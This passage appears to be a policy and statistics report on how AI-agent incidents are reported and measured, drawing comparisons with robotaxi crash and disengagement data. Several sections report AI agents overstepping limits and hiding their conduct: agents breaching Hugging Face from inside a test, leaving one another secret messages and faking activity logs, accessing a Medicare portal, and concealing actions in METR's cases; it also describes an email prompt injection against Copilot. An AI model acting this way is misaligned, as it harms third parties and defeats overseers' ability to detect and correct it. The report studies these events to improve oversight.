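| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing General Order | Mandatory | Physical impact with injury or damage | Yes, except some cheap contacts; no near misses |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
| California SB 53 | Mandatory | Critical safety incident | Only a model's deception of its developer to subvert safety controls |
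| New York RAISE Act | Mandatory from January 2027 | "Safety incident" in the 2025 bill | Untested |
| US guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary | Significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits | Near misses, if they created a foreseeable or imminent risk |

The word "uninstructed" narrows the federal definition. If an attacker plants a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, and the event is not primarily a control incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

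Excluding such cases makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether agents depart from their mandate by themselves. But it means an operator has to establish why an agent acted before deciding whether the event counts. Two AI companies with the same events could therefore report different numbers because one investigates more thoroughly. A robotaxi company reports a crash whoever caused it, and investigators can argue about the cause afterwards.

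### Two tests of the rules

SB 53 had its first major test when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the local news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

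That explanation is incomplete. Mission Local also reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the deception listed in the law. However, the law's reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and the breach began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Exempting evaluations is reasonable when developers provoke a model on purpose and nothing leaves the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend when the model attacks a real company from inside the test.

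OpenAI did notify European authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked the state to extend its law to make developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would cover that breach, but not the small failures that analysts need to study precursors.

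On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach under the state's Unfair Competition Law. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving the company's agents. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general also said OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents. These are allegations, and the 80 may include trivial events, but if the number is roughly right, the public had heard of only a small part of them.

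The second test is how quickly incidents are reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and months passed before anyone told the Australian government. Such a delay can happen because the developer detects the incident late or because it decides late to tell the government. A legal deadline shortens only the second kind of delay, because the deadline in a law such as SB 53 runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A robotaxi company normally learns of a crash within minutes. The October guidance asks companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. It also asks them to place "canaries" (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) outside the agent's intended limits, which might help developers detect incidents sooner.

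### What the missing events do to the analysis

Most public information about AI incidents comes from news reports or voluntary company disclosures. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles. Newspapers don't cover minor errors, such as an overwritten spreadsheet that a colleague restores in five minutes. Serious incidents are much more likely to become public because they have a victim and often involve a lawyer.

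Records are very different where staff report routinely. Wei and Heim cite a study of one hospital in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife, so high coverage is possible outside driving, at least for events as easy to recognize as a bird strike.

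For agents, the correction factor *p_s ÷ p_m* could be very large. Suppose that 10,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones occur, and that the public learns of 90% of the severe failures (*p_s*) but only 1% of the minor ones (*p_m*). The record would contain 100 minor failures and 9 severe ones, making minor failures appear 90 times as dangerous as they are.

Incident counts could still be compared over time if the share of incidents reported stayed constant, but it is unlikely to. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. If companies search their logs more thoroughly and the public learns of 3% of minor failures instead of 1%, the recorded number of minor failures triples and the recorded ratio of severe to minor failures falls by two-thirds, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. The rise in reported agent incidents during the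 summer of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that such incidents became more frequent.

An agent can also affect whether anyone records its failures. A car cannot hide a dent from its operator, but in more than half of the cases that METR collected, the agent took steps to hide what it had done. If newer agents hide their actions better, the number of recorded minor failures will fall even as the agents become more dangerous. Under the October guidance, operators should address this by keeping logs that agents cannot alter and by checking key facts with people and with models from a different family.

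The records also lack detail. Minor events predict severe ones better when both are of the same type, so an analyst has to know the type of each event. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database that records only the harm and a broad technical cause could put both in the same category. For agents, the equivalent detail is in the logs, which the public databases do not have.

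### What researchers propose

Ezell and colleagues want each incident report to give investigators the exact version of the model and the system, a list of the tools the agent had, and the relevant parts of the activity log without sensitive information. Developers would keep the complete logs, including the agent's written reasoning and the responses of its tools, and give them to investigators on request. They would also record software changes so that an analyst could separate failures by release.

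How long companies keep logs matters as much as what the logs contain. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies, and it stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the 2026 break-ins that happened in its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same and nobody had flagged it, the evidence would have been gone by then under a 30-day limit. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as for agents that can spend money.

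GovAI wants to change the law. Its brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. It also recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious events
- more reliable ways to tell which agent did what
- rules on what data developers must preserve
- required plans for fixing failures, with lessons shared across the industry

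The case for independent investigators is strong. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the breach, but Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 18 days, even though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Wei and Heim are more cautious about mandatory reporting. In most of the nine US industries they studied, reporting is mandatory for severe harm, while near misses usually reach authorities through voluntary systems. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They therefore suggest a separate system for each purpose, with channels for users and employees as well as companies. They also say that reducing near misses can reduce harm. Evidence from road crashes suggests that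 this is not true of all near misses, though it may be true of those that share causes with the harm.

### Cost, confidentiality and reluctance

The cost of writing reports is a weak reason to report fewer incidents. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and costs about $253 in labor, and that all the reporting companies together spend about $2.4 million a year on reports. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months. At $253 each, reporting all of them would have cost about $250,000.

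Reading the reports is a bigger problem. An NHTSA analyst screens most crash reports in about 15 minutes, so 1,000 alerts would take one analyst about six weeks. If thousands of companies reported every minor error by every agent, no agency could keep up. Regulators could ask for monthly counts of minor events by type and require full reports only for more serious ones. The Standing General Order already separates five-day reports from monthly ones in a similar way. The counts would need precise definitions. Wei and Heim describe car makers that exploited unclear rules on safety defects by denying that the defects existed or were related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the problems that NHTSA had identified.

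Confidentiality is a harder problem for agents than for cars. Police crash records already make most facts about a collision public, which is NHTSA's reason for publishing most of each report. An agent's log may contain a customer's emails, passwords or medical details, and it may help attackers by showing how the agent got past a security control. Redaction protects the people involved but can remove the detail that explains the failure. Giving investigators the full log and the public a summary is a reasonable compromise if someone outside the company can check the summary.

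Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests legal protection for developers that fear liability for what they disclose, and GovAI recommends trying such arrangements. The best precedent is in aviation, where NASA runs the US regulator's voluntary reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975.

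The October guidance resembles this arrangement in one respect, because neither NIST nor the National Security Agency regulates AI companies. But NASA runs a similar system for US railroads, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and already withhold technical details, would be more willing to join. Many of aviation's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A lawsuit that lists 80 incidents will probably make developers more careful about what they write down, unless disclosure comes with some protection.

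A mandate alone would not solve this, because outsiders can rarely tell when a company has broken it. A crash often leaves a dented car, a police file or an injured person who complains, any of which can expose a missing report. An agent's blocked attempt to open a forbidden file may leave only a line in the operator's own log. The October guidance asks companies to preserve records of such rejected actions where an investigation needs them. If companies kept all of these records and let auditors compare a sample with the monthly counts, a regulator could estimate *p_m* instead of guessing it.

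## Human interventions as warning signs

A rejected action is a failure that a safeguard stopped in time. Automated driving has a long public record of similar cases. Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last reports under that rule cover December 2024 to November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

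The reports exclude driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and with driver-assistance systems. They also exclude commercial service, which needs a different permit, so Waymo's paid driverless rides are missing. Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). It sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but CBT News reports that human drivers operate those cars with Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla therefore has no disengagements to report, but this is not evidence that its software is safe.

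### Why the counts mislead

The DMV noted that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Five days later, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used them to compare companies in *New CA DMV Numbers* (2026). Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro, which supplies the technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, 646. Zoox's cars disengaged about a third as often per mile as Waymo's, and although Zoox had only 20 disengagements, that is enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Its cars may be better, or it may test on easier streets or count fewer takeovers as disengagements.

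A single company's trend is not much easier to interpret. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2020) and 29,945 in the following year's reports, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). By 2025 the figure had fallen to 19,234, although Waymo was by then running a large driverless service. Its software probably did not get worse. More likely, Waymo no longer needed a test permit for the driving its cars did best, so the reports covered mostly harder driving.

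Definitions make an even bigger difference. California's rule covers certain safety-relevant takeovers, whereas *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every time the automated mode ends. The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, almost all of them in 2019 with a safety driver. It estimates that 29 disengagements, less than 0.1% of the total, would have led to contact with another road user. That implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. For the same year in California, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles. The two areas differ, but hardly by a factor of 60, so most of the gap must come from which takeovers Waymo counted.

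A company can also lower its published count by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make testing more dangerous without improving the software.

### What California counts now

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that end disengagement reporting (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies had doubted the value of the data for years, and the DMV accepts their argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that safety drivers often take over for routine reasons.

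The replacements are narrower. When a safety driver is aboard, companies must report each month any takeover in response to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For driverless cars, they must report immobilizations. They must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) and decelerates at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.

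The braking rule leaves little room for interpretation because a company can apply it automatically to the car's recorded motion. The system-failure rule requires more interpretation. For example, if the software works as designed but misjudges the speed of an oncoming car and the safety driver brakes, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction.

Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, so regulators need other warning signs for them. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the recent cases on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so neither disengagement reports nor crash reports would have included them. Waymo had recalled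 nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the fault after similar incidents in the spring. The DMV could act without a rate per mile because the same dangerous error had come back after a fix. Regulators could also check whether an AI agent's dangerous errors return after a fix, without first agreeing on a unit of exposure comparable to miles driven.

### Replaying the takeover

Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, recovered some of the value of disengagements by simulating what would have happened without the human. They followed these steps for each disengagement:

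1. Start the simulator with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Run the software version that the car was using, with the sensor data it had recorded.
2. Compare the car's simulated path with the paths that other road users actually took. If the paths never overlap, there is no collision.
3. If they do overlap, replace the other road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people react, which includes a response time and limits on braking and steering.
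4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the change in velocity and the direction of the force.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the safety driver speeds up again after seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross. In the simulation, the automated car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives through it, because the real vehicle had no reason to brake. A simulated driver who reacts to the slowing car would usually stop in time.

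The study counted 47 contacts, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Safety drivers prevented 27 of these. In two others, the car was hit after the takeover, but the study uses the simulated outcome without a takeover because it was worse.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly vehicles turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
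| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| All | 18 | 29 |
| Severe enough to deploy an airbag | 3 | 5 |

Without the replay, the contact rate would appear to be about 3.3 per million miles instead of 7.7, and the mix of crash types would be wrong. Rear-end collisions make up 14 of the 18 actual contacts but only 16 of all 47. A safety driver can brake when another car pulls out of a side road but can do little about a car coming up from behind, so safety drivers mainly prevented angled crashes and sideswipes. Angled crashes are more likely to be violent, and five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off airbags occurred only in the simulation.

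Other road users made errors in all eight of those cases. In most of the five simulated cases, Waymo's software seems to have been working normally when someone failed to yield. A company could therefore argue that the takeovers were not responses to a system failure and leave them out of California's new reports. The rule removes thousands of uninformative takeovers from the reports, but it may also remove the few that would have ended in a crash.

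The results depend on assumptions about how people would react. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react, so in the simulation the car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no crash to count. The simulation can also miss crashes, because a real driver may be looking at a phone when the simulated one brakes in time. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that simulating a range of possible reactions might be better than simulating just one. The study also leaves out most secondary collisions.

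None of the 47 contacts was in either of the two highest severity classes. Schwall and colleagues caution that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often such crashes happen. The study also comes from the company whose cars it assesses, and outsiders cannot check its proprietary models of human reactions.

Replay needs a faithful simulator, a short horizon and a defined outcome. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo tests its cars on closed courses to check, for example, that they brake as hard as the simulator assumes. Schwall and colleagues say that predicting people's behavior is difficult over long periods but feasible over a few seconds. For a car, the outcome is contact and the resulting change in velocity.

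### Interventions in an agent's work

Many agents ask permission before they act, and the user can refuse. The user can also interrupt an agent while it is working. Monitoring software can block an action or raise an alert, and an agent can stop by itself and hand the task back to the user.

Most publicly available figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but the approval rate comes from the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

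| Measure | Figure | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Request |
| Use of full auto-approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Session |
| User interruptions | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Turn |
| Interventions by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December | Session |
| Actions with some human involvement, simplest tasks | 87% | Tool call |
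| Actions with some human involvement, complex tasks | 67% | Tool call |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The two rows on human involvement cover customers' use of Claude through Anthropic's API rather than Claude Code.

As with automated driving, the rate at which people intervene with AI agents can change even when the system doesn't. With experience, users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more, so growing trust doesn't simply reduce intervention. Anthropic attributes this pattern to users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. Suppose a new user sees 100 permission requests a week and refuses three. After she switches to full auto-approval, she refuses none, but her interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per 100 turns. An analyst who counted refusals would conclude that the agent had become safer,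 and one who counted interruptions would conclude that it had become almost twice as bad, though the agent may not have changed at all.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, leaving at least 60 times as long for something to go wrong. Some of the rise in interruptions may reflect longer turns.

The company can also change the intervention counts. Anthropic has made auto mode, in which software replaces most of the user's approvals, the default on several of its plans, so users' refusals will fall sharply however the agents behave.

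Most interruptions are no more alarming than a routine disengagement. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

- 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections
- 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much
- 7% came because users had enough help to continue alone
- 7% came because users wanted to take the next step themselves
- 5% changed the requirements

None of these common reasons is that the agent was about to do something harmful. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories do not show how many.

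A refusal is also weaker evidence than a takeover because users may watch less closely than safety drivers. Waymo selects its safety drivers for their driving records, trains them, bans handheld phones and monitors them for drowsiness. If they do not intervene, the car was probably doing nothing obviously dangerous. Users of a coding agent have other work to do. Anthropic says their approvals can become habitual, and Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. The 97% could mean that nearly all requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them.

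Human involvement is also lowest on the hardest work. Anthropic says this is because nobody can approve every step of a long task and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. A company whose customers use agents mainly for simple edits could therefore record more human involvement per action than one whose customers use them to write compilers. Intervention rates are similarly hard to compare between driving companies that test on different roads.

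It can be better for an agent to hand tasks back more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. In 12% of cases it stops to request missing credentials or access, which is what its user would want. If a new version asked less often, it might have become more capable, or it might have started to guess. Fewer questions are therefore evidence of safety only if the tasks were equally hard and the results at least as good.

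A monitor's performance doesn't decline through boredom, and it applies the same criteria to every conversation until someone changes them. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor that raised about 1,000 moderate alerts flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had. This is stronger evidence if employees reported many interactions. If they had reported only ten, a monitor that catches 75% of problems would still have a 6% chance of flagging all ten (0.75¹⁰). The comparison also can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. Still, checking a monitor against independent reports is a good way to estimate its coverage, and other companies could do the same if they published the number of reports.

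### Whether replay can work for agents

Refused requests could be as useful as disengagements if someone worked out what the refused actions would have done. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 requests and its users refuse 300. Two of the approved actions destroy data that nobody can restore. An analyst runs the 300 refused actions on a copy of the system and finds that six of them would have done the same. The agent then proposed eight destructive actions, not two. (These numbers are invented.)

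Working out what would have happened without the intervention is easier for an AI agent than for a car, because a log can record the exact command the agent tried to run, so nobody has to estimate a trajectory. If the command would have changed only files on one computer, an analyst can restore a saved copy of that computer, run the command and count the lost files.

Simulating what would have happened next is harder for an AI agent than for a car. When Waymo simulates its car driving on for a few seconds, the recorded sensor data remain usable because the street looks much the same. A refused command never ran, so the log doesn't contain the reply the agent would have received. To simulate the rest, the analyst needs a working copy of every system the agent might have used next. That is practical for a company's test database, but not for a bank's website or a volunteer's software project.

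As with the invented police tip, the outcome may also depend on how people would have responded. If a user stops an agent from emailing a customer, an analyst could have a language model play the customer, but would have to check the model's reactions against those of real customers. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. Companies would first have to collect comparable records of how people respond to agents' mistaken messages, payments and requests.

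Whether replay is feasible therefore depends on where the agent's actions take effect. Replay should work for a coding agent confined to one project or an invoice agent that writes to one ledger, because the operator can copy everything the agent can change. It works poorly for an agent with a browser and an email account. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An analyst would most want to replay these actions, but some of them are among the hardest to replay.

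An analyst could still use the first two steps of Waymo's method to sort the refused actions. The analyst would first check whether each action would have affected anything outside the copied system, then measure the outcomes of those that would not. For the rest, a person would estimate the harm and record the assumptions behind the estimate, much as Waymo's analysts had to decide whether the wrong-way driver was impaired. The result would be less precise than a change in velocity, but much more informative than the number of refusals.

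Anthropic's study of autonomy reports why users interrupted, but not what would have happened if they had not. For auto mode, the company has published figures on whether the software would have prevented an action, and Willison points out that in 11% of the cases it would not have. This measures how well the safeguard works, but doesn't estimate the harm that would have followed.

To replay interventions, an operator would need to save the state of the agent's workspace whenever a user refused or interrupted, and to keep the old model available. Schwall and colleagues used the software that was in the car at the time because newer software already reflected the lessons of those disengagements. For the same reason, a replay with a newer model could not show what the old agent would have done.

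## Estimating rare severe failures from frequent minor ones

Waymo found no contacts in its two highest severity classes in 6.1 million miles of driving, even after replaying the takeovers. A count of zero still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be.

### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *p*, a fleet must drive so far that a clean record would be very unlikely at a rate of *p* or worse. That point comes when (1 − *p*)ⁿ has fallen to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

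*n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet needs about 3 ÷ *p* failure-free miles to show that its failure rate is below *p* per mile. Conversely, *n* failure-free miles show that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For Waymo's most severe contacts, this upper bound is one per 2 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious-injury crash about once per 5 million miles, so even if the two categories matched exactly, the clean record could not show that the cars were safer.

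*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the US research organization RAND, applies the formula to road deaths. In 2013, the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million failure-free miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and calculated the miles needed for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

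| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a rate 20% below the human one really is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

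The second row needs so many miles because the relative error of a count falls only with the square root of the count. To get within 20%, the fleet must record (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² deaths, or about 96. The mileage in the third row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement if it is real.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. It drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of the year in the four cities that Jang studied, so it has presumably passed 275 million since. In December 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* still quoted the 2016 finding that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. That finding is out of date for injuries and crashes, because Waymo has already driven more miles than any entry in the table requires. Whether it is out of date for deaths depends on the question.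 At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would need about 48 years to drive 8.8 billion miles and about 60 to drive 11 billion.

Passing 275 million miles also doesn't settle the first question about deaths, because the formula applies only if nobody died in any crash involving the cars, whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes no separate rate of fatal crashes. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. The benchmark is a national average that includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and it changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and, according to RAND testimony, 1.12 in 2015. At 1.12, the requirement falls to about 267 million miles, which Waymo had driven by June.

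### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had 94.82% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.011 per million miles, but with so few crashes, chance could easily have made the count one or six. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of crashes is 0.62 to 8.77. If the expected number were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more crashes, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing both limits by 271.3 million miles gives an interval from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles.

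The human benchmark of 0.21 is more than six times the upper limit, so Waymo's lower rate is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the reduction is less certain, with an interval from 85% to 99%. A worsening in safety would also take a long time to detect. If a software change doubled the rate, Waymo would still have a 15% chance of three or fewer serious crashes in its next 271 million miles. The true count may already be a few higher than three, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

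The same calculation for Waymo's 182 injury crashes gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, narrow enough to compare software releases or cities. Analysts therefore want to use the more frequent event to predict the rarer one.

Waymo's data show that the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can give the wrong estimate for automated driving. Human drivers have about 58 serious crashes for every 1,023 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 182 injury crashes should have come with about ten serious ones. Waymo had three, and the chance of three or fewer would be under 1%. Some of the difference may come from how Waymo counts serious crashes, but much of it probably reflects the mix of crash types, since nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. The ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes is about the same for Waymo and human drivers, so an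 analyst who had checked only that ratio would have trusted the human ratio for serious crashes too and overestimated them threefold.

### From near misses to crashes

Traffic engineers have an even worse shortage of events, because a single intersection may have only a few crashes in several years. Extreme value theory lets them estimate the crash rate from near misses. It doesn't require a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, because it estimates the chance of a crash from how the worst near misses are distributed. The method works like this:

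1. Choose a surrogate measure with a known value at the moment of contact. Time to collision is the usual choice because it reaches zero.
2. Reverse its sign, so that a near miss at 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5 and contact lies at 0. Larger values are now more dangerous.
3. Keep only the extremes. The analyst either takes the single worst value in each block of time, such as one cycle of the traffic lights, or keeps every value above a threshold.
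4. Fit a curve to those extremes. Theory supplies the family of curves in each case: the generalized extreme value distribution for the worst in each block, and the generalized Pareto distribution for values above a threshold. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the threshold version.
5. Calculate how much of the curve lies beyond 0. That is the estimated probability of a crash.

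In the simplest version of the block method, the crash risk per block is 1 − exp(−exp(*μ*/*σ*)), where *μ* is roughly the typical worst value and *σ* is the spread. Suppose the worst near miss in a traffic-light cycle is typically 1.6 seconds from contact, so *μ* is −1.6, and *σ* is 0.2. The risk is then about 1 in 3,000 cycles. If *σ* were 0.22, the risk would be about 1 in 1,400. A 10% increase in the spread roughly doubles the estimated crash rate because the estimate extrapolates so far beyond the data.

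Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, tested the block method at three intersections in Queensland, Australia, filming each for four weekdays between 6 am and 6 pm. Software extracted 2,772 to 3,829 rear-end conflicts per site. Their surrogate was a version of time to collision that allows for acceleration. They then used the fitted curves to estimate rear-end crashes over five years, counting only the same weekdays and hours in fair weather, a period about 260 times as long as they had filmed.

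| Intersection | Recorded crashes, 2015–2019 | Estimated crashes | 95% range of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appleby–Stafford | 6 | 4.7 | 0 to 31.7 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 16 | 10.4 | 0 to 30.9 |
| Logan–Kessels | 9 | 6.0 | 0 to 29.6 |

The method ranked the three sites correctly from only four days of video. But it underestimated crashes at every site, by 22% to 35%, and every range includes zero crashes. Hussain and colleagues point out that each estimate lies within the statistical margin of the recorded count, but this is a weak test because a guess of ten crashes for every intersection would also have passed. Three sites are also too few to tell whether the method usually underestimates crashes.

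*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compared the two ways of choosing extremes, using the time gaps between vehicles in 4,189 freeway lane changes. According to Hussain and colleagues' review, the threshold method did better, but the prediction errors were relatively high.

These studies estimate the number of crashes but not their severity. Time to collision reaches zero in both a 3 mph tap and a 40 mph impact, so estimating the rate of serious injuries also requires a model of speed and injury.

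### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

The closest method for AI models comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also fit the tail of a distribution, but their surrogate is a query's "elicitation probability". A language model can answer the same query differently each time, and the elicitation probability is the chance that an answer shows some unwanted behavior. If a query produces one dangerous answer in 10,000 tries, its elicitation probability is about 1 in 10,000. A tester who asked it only once would almost certainly see a safe answer.

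Jones and colleagues turn each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and rank the queries by it. If the tail has the shape they expect, the highest scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst query elicits a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst with probability 10⁻⁶. The tenth worst of 1,000 approximates the worst expected among 100, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If that trend continues, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the dangerous answer about 1.7% of the time. If the worst query in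 the test had been a third as likely to do so, the forecast would have been 0.3%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes their forecasts sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

The method was tested by hiding most of a large set of queries and forecasting the worst one in the hidden part. In one experiment, an AI system wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits all the queries instead of only the worst. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the misses were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about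 3,000. Most of the forecast probabilities were tiny, though, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, since a low forecast could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

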